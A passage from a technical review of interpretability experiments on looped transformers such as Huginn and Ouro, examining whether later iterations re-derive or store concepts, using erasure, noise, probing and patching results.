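The table gives the number of answers that stayed correct. Erasing ten directions in the final window left no answers correct, but erasing ten in the earlier window changed only one. Erasing ten random directions in all three windows left 26 answers correct, so the damage in the final window depended on which directions were erased.

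The same pattern appeared when they replaced one concept with another. Making the swap in the final window changed the answer as intended in 25 of 192 trials, the same number as making it in all three windows together. Making it in the earlier window worked in only 5. Huginn answered fewer than half of these questions correctly without any intervention, which partly explains the low success rates.

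If the core had computed the answer once and stored it in the erased directions, the earlier erasure should have done as much damage as the later one. The recovery fits re-derivation, and because e stayed at full strength, the result doesn't depend on giving the core an unfamiliar input. But the state may have held another copy of the answer elsewhere. Even 50 concept directions reconstructed only about 10 percent of the variance in Huginn's state, so erasing ten left most of it in place. Wang and Reid also left the core's layers on, so the experiment doesn't show which computation restored the answer.

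### Noise in the starting state

The noise test by Olszowiec and colleagues, which broke the carry loops but not the re-read loops, is also relevant to how quickly an old state stops influencing Huginn. An amplitude of 4 means noise four times as large as the starting state. The researchers used 100 prompts from each of seven sets, including harmful requests, factual questions and exam questions, and generated three answers per prompt at each noise amplitude.

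The table shows the percentage of answers to the safety test sets that were fluent and on topic. An answer counted as on topic if its opening contained at least 15 percent of the request's content words, so the measure is coarse. Parcae and Rec-OLMo have low scores even without noise because they are base models that often repeat themselves.

| Model | Type of loop | No noise | 2 times | 4 times | 50 times |
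|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Carry | 75 | 51 | 1 | not tested |
| Ouro-2.6B | Carry | 79 | 70 | 0 | not tested |
| Huginn | Re-read | 63 | not tested | 54 | 63 |
| Parcae-1.3B | Re-read | 35 | not tested | 34 | 29 |
| Rec-OLMo | Re-read | 44 | not tested | 45 | 44 |

The carry models failed in stages. Up to an amplitude of 1, the Ouro models answered about as well as before. At 2, Ouro-1.4B still wrote mostly readable text but often misread the request, and its refusal rate on safety prompts fell from 73 percent to about 25 percent. Of the 73 answers that no longer refused, only 12 followed the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless question that the user had not asked. At 4, the carry models produced broken text or fluent passages about unrelated subjects such as mathematics and Python. Olszowiec and colleagues call this "prompt amnesia", because the models could still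 produce language but had lost the prompt.

The paper's main text says the noise affected only the last prompt position, but its formal definition covers every position. The definition fits the results better, because with noise at a single position, a carry model would still have the rest of the prompt in its state.

Noise changed Huginn's answers but not their overall quality. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, their similarity to the noise-free answers was 0.65 at an amplitude of 4 and 0.63 at 50. At the two largest amplitudes, Huginn lost 14 of its 90 original refusals and gained 15 new ones, so its refusal rate stayed at 7 percent.

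Huginn's architecture helps explain why the strength of the noise hardly mattered. In the first iteration, a starting state fifty times its usual size would almost completely drown out e. But Huginn rescales its state at the end of every iteration, so e should be back at its usual relative strength in the second. Huginn would then lose roughly one of its 16 iterations to the noise. Parcae doesn't rescale its state, so the noise decays gradually. At a carry of 0.5, noise of amplitude 50 would still be about three times the size of the original starting state after four of Parcae's eight iterations. This may be why Parcae's similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.39 when the amplitude rose from 4 to 50.

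### What training from random starts contributes

Injection makes recovery possible, but the core also has to learn to let the injected input e override the state. Huginn's core learned this because it was trained from random starting states, and relying on them would have caused errors.

Training also discouraged long storage, because Geiping and colleagues saved memory by computing gradients through only the last eight iterations. If keeping a feature in the state for twenty iterations would have improved a prediction, there was no direct training signal for the first twelve. The prelude did get gradients through every injection in the last eight iterations. This favours a core that uses the latest copy of e, although a core that learned to store a feature for eight iterations might also store it for longer.

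Ouro never had to recover from a random start, and it could not have because it has no injection. LoopUS, another carry loop, was as fragile as Ouro, although it runs for up to 20 iterations and has a gate that smooths changes to its state. Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that neither depth nor smoothing predicts robustness.

All three re-read models in the test had both injection and random starts, and all five carry models had neither, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of injection from those of random starts. Testing a model with injection that always started from e would help. If large noise disrupted that model, injection alone would not be enough to make a model re-read its input.

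Training with varied iteration counts does not seem to be enough either. In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) measured how five model configurations, including two ordinary transformers, respond to small disturbances. Only Huginn shrank them. When they trained another looped model for 1,000 further steps with varied iteration counts, its predictions became better calibrated at different depths, but it still amplified disturbances.

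One measurement seems to conflict with the evidence that Huginn's loop quickly loses the effect of its starting state. Olszowiec and colleagues compared its hidden states in noisy and noise-free runs, and the difference at the last iteration was still 93 to 97 percent as large as after the first. But they averaged over the tokens of the generated answers, which received no noise directly. Once two answers differ by a word, every later token has a different context, so its hidden states should differ however quickly the effect of the starting state fades. Measuring the difference at the last prompt position, before the model has generated anything, would avoid this problem.

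## Ouro: re-derivation without input injection

Because Ouro receives the prompt only once, injection cannot explain why a concept returns after an experimenter removes it from the state. Wang and Reid edited Ouro-2.6B in much the same way as they edited Huginn, and later loops often undid a change made in an earlier one. They conclude that each loop re-derives its content. Their results support this in part, but a loop can also restore a concept by copying it from somewhere the edit did not reach.

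### Loop ends that resemble answers

Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Zhu and colleagues trained the prediction after every loop. For each token, the loss is

L = p₁ℓ₁ + p₂ℓ₂ + p₃ℓ₃ + p₄ℓ₄ − β·H(p)

Here ℓ_t is the prediction error after loop t. The weights p_t, which add up to 1, come from a small learned gate that sets how likely the model is to stop after each loop. H(p) is the entropy of these weights, which is largest when all four are equal. Subtracting it, scaled by the constant β, discourages the gate from putting all the weight on one loop.

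The same output head therefore has to read the state at the end of every loop. Accuracy on MMLU exam questions rises from 51.6 percent after one loop to 67.6 percent after two, 73.6 percent after three and 74.6 percent after four.

Wang and Reid applied the output head directly to states throughout the model. In the middle of a loop, the top-ranked token matched the model's final prediction at only 1 to 7 percent of positions. At the ends of loops, the top-ranked token was correct at 64 to 71 percent of positions. After the third loop, it already matched the model's final prediction at 92 percent of positions.

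The next loop begins with the same layers that processed the token embeddings in loop 1. According to Wang and Reid, each loop decodes its results into a state close to output tokens, and the next loop re-encodes that state into an internal representation. Consistent with this, Blayney and colleagues found that attention widens and narrows across the layers of an Ouro loop much as it does across the full depth of ordinary Llama models. Each loop seems to repeat all the stages of an ordinary model instead of continuing where the previous loop stopped.

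### "Italy" on both sides of the boundary

The riddle about the currency of the boot-shaped country is an example of this handover. The Jacobian lens uses average derivatives to estimate how a state affects a later one. In the middle layers of loop 1, it yields only words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". "Italy" appears in loop 2 and remains in loops 3 and 4.

Wang and Reid tested whether the "Italy" in loop 3 comes directly from loop 2. They used the average derivatives to carry a state forward to a later layer and checked whether "Italy" was still readable there. They ran the same test on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer with 64 distinct layers.

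| Carried from and to | Layer runs apart | Cosine similarity of the whole state | "Italy" still readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from the middle layers to a later layer | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, from the middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

Between loops 2 and 3, the component for "Italy" fell to about a tenth of the value it had in loop 3 and was no stronger than the components for control concepts. The state as a whole kept 27 to 46 percent of its size.

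Distance alone seems an unlikely explanation, because Qwen preserved the concept over 39 layer runs despite a worse match of the whole state. But Qwen is a different model, and within Ouro every successful transport covered at most 23 layer runs and every failed one at least 32. A transport of 35 layer runs inside one loop would be a closer control than Qwen.

The failure also doesn't show that "Italy" is lost at the boundary. The concept was readable at the end of loop 2, which is the state loop 3 receives. Loop 3 may encode it in a way that average derivatives miss. Suppose a feature s is +1 or −1 at the end of a loop, and the next loop stores it as s·c, where c is another entry that is +1 for half of all prompts and −1 for the rest. The derivative with respect to s is c, which averages to zero, but a later layer that also has c can still recover s perfectly. In that case the loop would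 have re-encoded "Italy" without solving the riddle again.

Wang and Reid also checked whether the average effect of a long stretch of computation equals the product of the average effects of its two parts. If M₁ contains the derivatives up to a cut and M₂ those after it, they compared the average of M₂M₁ with the average of M₂ times the average of M₁. The cosine similarity between the two matrices was 0.94 to 1.00 with the cut at Ouro's loop ends, and 0.25 to 0.84 with the cut at the ends of Huginn's iterations. So in Ouro, how later loops respond to a change depends little on how that change reached the loop end in a particular prompt. We would expect this if each loop passes on a self-contained summary, but the comparison doesn't test whether the summary includes "Italy".

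### Replacing a concept

Stronger evidence comes from editing the state and observing how later loops process it. Wang and Reid used questions whose answers depend on a country, a month, an animal or a number. They took the state's component along the original concept's direction and moved it onto another concept's direction, then counted how often the answer changed to the one the new concept implied. Each edit covered every token position in the middle layers of the chosen loops. Without edits, Ouro answered 42 of 64 questions correctly.

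| Loops edited | Countries, of 48 | Months, of 48 | Animals, of 48 | All 192 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 38% |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 21% |
| 3 only | not reported | not reported | not reported | 29% |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 25% |

The totals include 48 trials with numbers, where no edit ever worked.

When an edit to loop 2 alone failed, the new answer's median rank fell from 7 at the end of that loop to 44 at the end of loop 4, and the original answer returned to rank 1. The final ranks are partly a result of selecting only failed trials, since a trial counts as failed when the new answer does not win. The rank of 7 is more informative because it shows that the edit had begun to work before the later loops reversed it.

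An edit to loop 4 must fail for another reason, because no loop runs after it. In unedited runs, the original answer usually reaches rank 1 by the end of loop 2, so it is already settled by loop 4. In the failed trials, editing loop 4 raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11. When editing all three loops succeeded, the original answer dropped to a median rank of 294.

This resistance in loop 4 is a sign of storage. If loop 4 computed its answer entirely from the concept in its middle layers, changing the concept there should have changed the answer. Some of the answer appears to have carried over from loop 3, although the early layers of loop 4 may also have used the original concept before the edit began.

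Loop 3 has the highest success rate of the single loops, possibly because it leaves less time for repair than loop 2 and has a less settled answer than loop 4. But the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap (15 to 27 percent for loop 2, 23 to 36 for loop 3 and 19 to 31 for loop 4), so the order of the three could be due to chance.

The evidence for re-derivation is less general than the totals suggest. For countries, editing loop 2 alone worked 31 times and editing all three loops worked 33 times, so later loops rarely restored the original country. Nearly all of the difference comes from months and animals, where editing loop 2 alone worked 9 times and editing all three worked 40 times. Wang and Reid relate this to how distinct the concepts are inside the model. The directions for different months have an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.36 for countries, so swapping one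 month for another changes the state less. This doesn't explain the result for animals, whose similarity of 0.39 is close to that of countries.

### Erasing one direction or ten

Wang and Reid also removed concepts without replacing them, using 42 prompts that Ouro had answered correctly. The table shows how many answers stayed correct.

| Erased at every position | Loop 2 only | Loop 4 only | Loops 2, 3 and 4 |
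|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the concept in the question | 42 | 32 | 30 |
| Ten concept directions that best reconstruct the state | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten random token directions | not tested | not tested | 37 |

Removing the concept's direction in loop 2 changed no answers, but removing it in loop 4 changed ten. Repair by loops 3 and 4 explains this difference better than spare copies of the concept elsewhere in the state, which should have protected the answers against the removal in loop 4 as well.

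The later loops could not repair the damage from erasing ten directions. Removing ten random directions in all three loops left 88 percent of answers correct, so the number of directions removed does not explain the damage.

There are two plausible reasons the wider erasure did so much more damage. After the narrow erasure, later loops may have rebuilt the concept from related directions at the same position, which the wider erasure also removed. Or they may have re-derived it from the clue in the question, which the wider erasure damaged. Wang and Reid chose the ten directions separately for each layer and position, so the wider erasure probably removed much of the information about boots at the word "boot" as well, and with it the second possible source.

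A narrower version of the experiment could separate them by erasing the ten directions only at the last position, which would leave the clue intact elsewhere in the prompt. If the answer then returned, it would probably have come from other positions.

### The reasoning-tuned checkpoint

The same pattern appears in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which Zhu's team fine-tuned from the base model on about 8.3 million examples of mathematics, code, science and conversation. Replacing a concept in loops 2 to 4 together succeeded in 35 percent of trials, compared with 17 percent for loop 2 alone, 28 percent for loop 3 and 26 percent for loop 4. Erasing one direction in loop 2 left 97 percent of correct answers intact, while erasing ten directions left 4 of 38 (11 percent).

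This shows that the pattern is not a fragile property of one checkpoint, but it is not an independent replication because the tuned model started from the base model's weights. Another model trained from scratch with the same loss might behave differently.

### Fetching the answer again from other positions

Wang and Reid did not block attention, so their experiments cannot show whether a later loop restores a concept from other positions. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (Mu and Wang, 2026) reports attention experiments showing that Ouro's later loops do retrieve information from other positions.

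The prompts listed facts such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", then asked for the colour in Bob's box. Each prompt had four people, four boxes and four colours, and the researchers scored only the four colours, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Ouro-2.6B was right 65 percent of the time after loop 1 and 99.5 percent after loop 3.

In one experiment, Mu and Wang used a donor prompt with a question about the same person, but with that person assigned a different box. In loop 3, they replaced the attention queries at the last position with the donor's, in every layer and head. The queries determine what the last position attends to, while the facts at all earlier positions still came from the original prompt. The donor's answer differed from both the original answer and the colour listed for the donor's box in the original prompt.

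Ouro-2.6B gave the original prompt's colour for the donor's box in 45.8 percent of cases, its own correct answer in 10.8 percent, and the donor's answer in 7.2 percent. The corresponding figures for Ouro-1.4B were 49.2, 14.7 and 9.0 percent.

This is good evidence that loop 3 retrieves the colour again. In a separate set of 600 questions, the larger model corrected only 12 wrong answers in loop 3, so it almost always had the correct answer by the end of loop 2. Different queries often led the model to another fact in the same prompt, but they should have made little difference if loop 3 had merely kept the answer from loop 2.

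Some of the effect depended on a fact's position in the list. In another 36.2 percent of cases, Ouro-2.6B gave the colour from the line where the donor's answer had been. The researchers did not vary the order of the lines independently of the boxes, so they couldn't fully separate the two ways of finding a fact. A similar swap on natural questions with Wikipedia passages produced no clear redirection, so the finding may not extend much beyond simple lists of facts.

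Freezing the queries also showed that later loops depend on recomputing them. When Mu and Wang froze the last position's queries at their loop-1 values during loops 2 to 4, both models lost everything they had gained from looping on these questions. Freezing the query at an irrelevant position had almost no effect.

However, the representation of the prompt at the other positions also changes between loops. In Ouro-2.6B, freezing the keys and values at all positions before the last also removed the whole gain. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that Ouro needs separate keys and values for the prompt in each loop, and that reusing one set across loops lowered its score on the mathematics test GSM8K by more than ten points. Injection gives Huginn the same encoding of the prompt in every loop, but Ouro's later loops have to read a version that earlier loops have already changed.

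Even the fourth loop can retrieve facts in this way. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, lightly fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B on stories in which people pass a letter along, and added a trained linear layer between loops. They then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads in loop 4 from one story into another. In 71.1 percent of 256 pairs, the model named the person reached by applying the first story's attention patterns to the second story's facts. Because of the fine-tuning and the added layer, this result is better evidence of what Ouro's architecture can do than of how the released model behaves.

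Together, these results make it plausible that the repairs Wang and Reid observed used information from other positions. Researchers could test this directly by erasing a concept in loop 2 and then stopping the last position from attending to earlier positions in loops 3 and 4. If the concept still returned, the loop must have rebuilt it from what remained at the last position.

### Why Ouro and Huginn do not isolate injection

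Injection may not explain the differences between Ouro and Huginn. Only Huginn receives its input at every iteration, but the models also differ in their training loss, which in Huginn covers only the output after the last iteration.

Loop size also matters, because one Ouro loop contains as many layer runs as twelve Huginn iterations. Huginn preserves a concept for about two iterations, or eight layer runs, which is a sixth of an Ouro loop. Ouro can therefore preserve a concept for longer than Huginn does and still have to re-encode it at the next loop boundary. An Ouro loop may also be long enough to solve a riddle from scratch, whereas Huginn's four-layer core probably has to divide the work among several iterations.

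Wang and Reid attribute the loss of linear transport in Ouro to its training loss, not to looping itself. They reason that Huginn also loops, but has no such loss at its iteration boundaries and keeps its content readable throughout. Their own experiments weaken this argument, because Huginn's content disappeared when they cut input injection. Its persistence with injection therefore doesn't show that an iteration boundary without a training loss preserves content.

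### Training runs that would isolate it

A cleaner experiment would train four small models that differ only in whether they receive injection and whether the loss covers every loop or only the last. All four would use the same data, initial weights, starting state, number of iterations and layers in the loop.

| | Loss after the last loop only | Loss after every loop |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | Is a concept easier to carry across the boundary without supervision there? | Does Ouro's pattern appear again? |
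| Injection | Does the model rely on fresh input, as Huginn does? | Does injection change how the model repairs an erased concept? |

If the loss causes the re-encoding, linear transport should fail across the boundary in both models with a loss after every loop and succeed in the other two. If injection lets a loop do without storage, the injected models should recover better from a wide erasure and depend more on the input injected afterwards. Repeating all four with a shorter loop would isolate the effect of loop size.

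Parts of this design already exist. Marchenko et al. and Huang et al. trained models with and without injection, so running the erasures on those models could answer part of the question without new training. Wu et al. trained five matched pairs of small models to follow paths through a graph, and found that changing the supervision of intermediate loops changed which steps a later edit to the state could trigger. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) compares a loss on final results with one that includes intermediate results, using two-layer looped transformers that all receive their input by addition. None of these experiments varies both injection and supervision.

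In the untrained models that Blayney and colleagues tested, Ouro's normalisation arrangement was unstable even with injection. Adding injection to an exact copy of Ouro could therefore make injection look less useful than it would be in a design suited to it. The four models should use a normalisation arrangement that trains well in every cell of the table. Each should be trained with several random seeds, because differences between runs could otherwise be mistaken for effects of injection.

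## Features the loop computes that the input does not show

In Fatima's study, a probe could read the reward leak before the loop began. A feature that the loop computes should become readable only at a later iteration, and changing it should change the answer. Researchers can rarely test this on ordinary text because nobody knows which intermediate steps a model should take. Synthetic tasks make the test possible because each step has one correct result.

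### Following arrows around a cycle

*Inside the Loop* uses a task of this kind. Each prompt lists, in shuffled order, 16 arrows that connect 16 numbered nodes in a single cycle. It then gives a starting node and a number of hops, and the model must give the node where the walk ends. If the arrows include 5 → 12, 12 → 1, 1 → 8 and 8 → 14, four hops from node 5 lead to node 14. The prompt shows every node's number but not its place in the walk, and the model cannot look up the third node until it has found the second.

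The main model has 3.2 million parameters and runs a block of four layers eight times. It has no prelude, coda or input injection, and each iteration adds only a learned vector that marks the iteration number, so nothing can re-supply an intermediate node. The training loss covers only the output after the last iteration.

For each hop, the researchers trained a separate linear probe after every layer run to predict the node reached from the state at the space just before the answer. They trained the probes on 4,000 prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. They counted a node as readable if the probe's selectivity, measured against shuffled labels, was at least 50 percentage points. The space has the same embedding in every prompt, so a probe on that embedding could do no better than chance. Probes on an untrained loop also stayed within a percentage point of chance, so random layers don't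 make these nodes readable.

The table shows the layer run at which each node first became readable on four-hop questions. It includes three training runs of the looped model and three of an ordinary transformer with 32 distinct layers, all with the same learning rate.

| Model | First hop | Second hop | Third hop | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
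| Looped, run 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Ordinary, run 1 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 2 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
| Ordinary, run 3 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |

Each iteration consists of four layer runs, so in the first looped run the four nodes became readable in iterations 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary model found almost everything in its last eight layers. It spread the hops out more when the researchers also trained predictions from its intermediate layers, so a model can produce such a sequence without sharing weights.

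The number of reasoning hops per iteration depended on how many iterations the model had. On eight-hop questions, a two-layer block with 16 iterations made about one hop per iteration in two of three runs and finished by iteration 12. The four-layer block needed two iterations for the first hop and later made two hops in a single iteration. An eight-layer block with only four iterations made several hops per iteration.

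In the third run of the 16-iteration model, a linear probe could never read the second to seventh hops, yet the model answered 99 percent of the eight-hop questions correctly. A linear probe can evidently miss a computation that produces correct answers.

### Whether the answer depends on the intermediate nodes

Nodes became harder to decode after the walk passed them. In the main model, a probe's selectivity for a node stayed above half its peak for only about two more iterations. If every iteration had re-derived the whole walk from the start, the early nodes should have stayed decodable. The model seems instead to continue from where the previous iteration stopped.

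The patching experiments on these models support this. In most runs, replacing the state after only two of eight iterations with the state from a walk that started at another node made the model give that other walk's answer. The questions needed six hops, and the walk had usually just begun by the second iteration, so the patched state probably did not contain the finished answer and the later iterations had to compute it. An untrained model gave neither walk's answer.

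This is causal evidence that the answer depends on the patched state, but it does not show that the answer depends on the node the probe reads there. The researchers replaced the whole vector at two positions, which may also have contained the donor's starting node. In the run where the patch worked fully only after the sixth iteration, a probe could read the first hop of four-hop questions by the end of the second iteration. A node can therefore be readable before that position fully determines the answer.

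*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* reports a more specific test, on models that follow chains of relations between entities using facts stored in their weights. The researchers replaced only the part of the state along the directions their probe used to identify the current entity. The replacement came from a donor run that had a different entity at that point but the same relations still to follow.

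On ten-relation chains, patching from a donor made the model give the answer implied by the donor's entity in 79 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the iteration. From the second iteration on, equally large patches along random directions succeeded 68 to 82 percentage points less often. The first-iteration result is much weaker because random patches succeeded 51 percent of the time there. Patching from donors that had reached the same entity by a different route left the original answer unchanged in more than 99.5 percent of cases, so the patch itself did little damage. These controls are good evidence that the later steps use the entity the probe detects.

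The same patches showed that one iteration can advance two entities along the chain. After patches at iterations 2 to 4, the next two entities in the donor's chain became the probes' top choices within one further iteration in 81 to 98 percent of cases.

A model can have enough iterations for a task and still fail to combine the steps reliably. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports on a looped transformer that ran exactly two iterations on questions that required combining two facts. Looping helped, but accuracy remained far from perfect, especially on questions unlike those in training. The intermediate entity could be decodable but in a form the next iteration was not suited to use.

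### Huginn's arithmetic

Lu and colleagues looked for a similar sequence in Huginn, using problems such as 2 × 3 + 1. If the model worked in steps, 6 should become readable before 7. They told the model to answer without written reasoning and ran it for 16 iterations. It solved only 19 percent of the 2,000 problems. From the solved problems, they selected 67 whose intermediate and final results were different single digits.

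They decoded the states in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's output head directly to a state, while the coda lens first passes the state through Huginn's coda. The two lenses gave very different results. After the fourth core layer, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first core layer, the logit lens gave mostly numbers and the coda lens gave words such as "clarification".

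Lu and colleagues used the most interpretable layer for each lens and found that the intermediate and final results both rose in rank within the first few iterations. The final result generally ranked higher, the opposite of what we would expect if the model calculated step by step. Around iteration 6, the two changed places in most examples. They suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer there, but they did not test this.

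Their only control token was "the". A digit unrelated to the problem would have been a better control, since asking for a number might raise the rank of every digit. They found little evidence of step-by-step latent reasoning but did not rule it out, and recommended activation patching as a next step.

Later work weakens the negative result without reversing it. In *Inside the Loop*, the logit lens revealed the walk in only one training run for each number of iterations, while linear probes detected every hop of four-hop questions in most runs. Lu and colleagues did not train probes, so they could have missed such a sequence. The "Tokyo" example from Wang and Reid shows that Huginn can compute something the prompt does not state, but it does not show that the model takes one step per iteration.

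Probes can also find an intermediate result that the model never computed. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) examines this problem in two-step arithmetic, such as (4 + 5) − 2 = 7. The intermediate result, 9, is also the answer plus the last number, so a linear probe can recover it by adding the two if the state contains both. In Ouro-1.4B, the study could not distinguish the signal for the intermediate result from this sum.

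### How Ouro's answers change between loops

Zhu and colleagues used linear probes to study whether Ouro's later loops revise its decisions. They chose Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for judging whether two short questions mean the same thing. For loops 2, 3 and 4 of Ouro-1.4B, they trained probes after each layer to predict the answer the model would give at the end of that loop.

The probes' AUROC rose quickly within each loop, but the state at the end of one loop did not reliably predict the answer at the end of the next. Over 1,000 question pairs, loops 2 and 3 gave the same answer 551 times, and loops 2 and 4 only 361 times. By contrast, a probe on the ordinary reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking predicted the model's eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.99. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the computation in Ouro's loops affects the answer, whereas the Qwen model's written reasoning hardly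 does.

The 36 percent agreement is below the 50 percent expected from two coin flips, which shows that the answers change, but a general shift towards one answer could produce it. If the answer were "same" for 90 percent of the pairs at loop 2 and 33 percent at loop 4, unrelated decisions would agree about 36 percent of the time. The probes also predict the model's own answer, not whether the questions match, so they detect a revised decision that may or may not reflect a better analysis of the questions.

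Mu and Wang provide better evidence of new computation in Ouro. On their questions about the colour in a person's box, which required combining two facts, Ouro-1.4B's accuracy rose from 58 percent after loop 1 to 94 percent after loop 3. The model answered almost all the questions that needed only one fact correctly from the start, so the gain came mainly from combining facts.

When the last position's attention queries from loop 3 were copied into loop 1, loop 1 answered 90 percent of the questions that it had originally got wrong and loop 3 had got right. In Ouro-2.6B the figure was 97 percent. With queries from a different question, the figures were only 24 and 21 percent, about the same as guessing among the four colours. The later loops had evidently computed what to look for, and loop 1 could use that information when given it. On natural questions the effect was smaller in Ouro-2.6B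 and absent in Ouro-1.4B.

### When models settle on a token

On ordinary generated text, most models seem to depend on the loop much less. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded the top-ranked next token after every iteration and counted a token as decided once the top choice stopped changing. They tested the models on mathematics problems, simple arithmetic, and a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. In six of the eight models, 76 to 89 percent of answer tokens were decided at the first iteration.

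The table gives averages over four prompt sets, except for the range in the fourth column. The second column is the total number of layers that run before the first prediction, including any prelude and coda.

| Model | Layers before first prediction | Decided at first iteration (%) | Iteration by which 90% are decided | Change in probabilities after the decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 80 | 2–5 of 6 | 77 |
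| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 24 | 76 | 2–4 of 6 | 73 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 89 | 1–2 of 6 | 82 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 48 | 85 | 2–3 of 6 | 80 |
| LoopUS | 28 | 33 | 2 of 20 | 35 |
| Parcae-1.3B | 24 | 88 | 2–3 of 8 | 86 |
| Huginn | 8 | 33 | 8–11 of 16 | 46 |
| Rec-OLMo | 14 | 88 | 1–2 of 16 | 88 |

Huginn is the only model that settles gradually. This may be partly because it makes its first prediction after only eight layers. By iteration 8, it has run 36 layers. But layer count cannot be the whole explanation, since LoopUS runs 28 layers before its first prediction and still changes most of its choices in the second iteration.

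Harder problems barely changed these patterns. In every model, the number of top-token changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest of five levels of mathematics problems. The exception was Huginn on arithmetic, where the number rose from 1.3 to 1.7 as the operands grew from one digit to three.

Olszowiec and colleagues measured accuracy on the prompts, where the true next token is known, and found that it changed differently over the iterations in each model family. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45 to 62 percent, with most of the gain by iteration 10. Parcae and Rec-OLMo gained two to four points in the first few iterations and then stayed level. The base Ouro models were most accurate at iteration 3 or 4, and running Ouro-1.4B for two more iterations than in training lowered its accuracy from 60.5 to 58.0 percent. The Ouro-Thinking models were most accurate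 at iteration 1 or 2 on most prompts. Over six iterations, the smaller one went from wrong to right on 7.0 percent of tokens and from right to wrong on 9.1 percent.

Problem-solving results give the opposite impression of the Thinking models. Zhu and colleagues report these percentage scores on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

| Model | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
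|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 39.3 |

Both findings can be true because a few wrong tokens can ruin a solution. If one token in a hundred needs a later loop, and a mistake on any of these tokens makes the solution fail, a 500-token solution would succeed less than 1 percent of the time with a single loop. Olszowiec and colleagues also tested the first iteration on text that the full loop had written, whereas a model limited to one loop has to continue from its own mistakes.

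### Confidence and new features

In the six models that decide early, 73 to 88 percent of the change in the output probabilities came after the decision. Much of this later change is a rise in the probability of the token already chosen. For example, if the scores of two candidate tokens rise from 2 and 1 to 6 and 3, the first token's probability rises from 73 to 95 percent while its rank stays the same. The loop can produce this change without computing anything new about the prompt.

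The share of change after a decision is also a poor measure of how important that change is. Olszowiec and colleagues measured change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With two candidates, raising the favourite from 60 to 95 percent gives a divergence of 0.33. A shift from 51–49 to 49–51 gives only 0.0008, but it replaces the favourite and is the only one of the two changes that alters the model's output.

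Even if the prediction settles in an early iteration, later iterations may still compute new features. Later tokens can attend to the states these iterations produce at the current position, so a new feature there may affect a word much further on. Intermediate steps can also be missing from the output. In the permutation models, for example, the output head gave only the final answer, while probes could recover the intermediate nodes.

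To tell new features from confidence, researchers would have to check when a property that the input does not reveal first becomes readable.

### Why synthetic tasks and ordinary text give different results

Each step of the permutation task depends on the one before, and the model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Training also includes questions of every length, so the model practises giving the result of each step as a final answer. Predicting most tokens in ordinary text requires no such chain of steps, and many tokens complete a phrase or number that the preceding text has already determined.

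Written reasoning further reduces the need for iterations, because the model can put an intermediate result into the text and read it back. A harder mathematics problem may then require a longer solution but no more iterations per token. On the word problems in GSM8K, Lu and colleagues measured an accuracy of at least 24.9 percent for Huginn with written reasoning. Without it, accuracy rose only from 3.1 percent at four iterations to 4.9 percent at 32, and more iterations brought no further gain.

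This may also explain why Wang and Reid found that Huginn and Ouro both settle later on harder tasks, while Olszowiec and colleagues found almost no effect of difficulty. In Wang and Reid's riddles, all the difficulty is in one answer, whereas Olszowiec and colleagues averaged over written solutions, which include many easy tokens.

The training loss also affects when information becomes readable. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* compares eight pairs of models that recall facts about invented people. Models trained with a loss only after the last loop took 2.0 to 6.8 loops to make 95 percent of the eventually readable information available. Models trained with a loss after every loop and a separate normalisation for each output took one loop. Ouro was also trained with a loss after every loop, so its early answers may reflect its training as much as the difficulty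 of the text.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proposes measuring how the number of iterations a loop needs depends on problem size. The number may stay constant, grow logarithmically or grow linearly, and each pattern points to a different mechanism. The study attributes the pattern a model learns to training pressure, not to recurrence itself. The difficulty levels of mathematics problems are not a suitable measure of problem size here, because a harder problem does not necessarily contain a longer chain of dependent steps.
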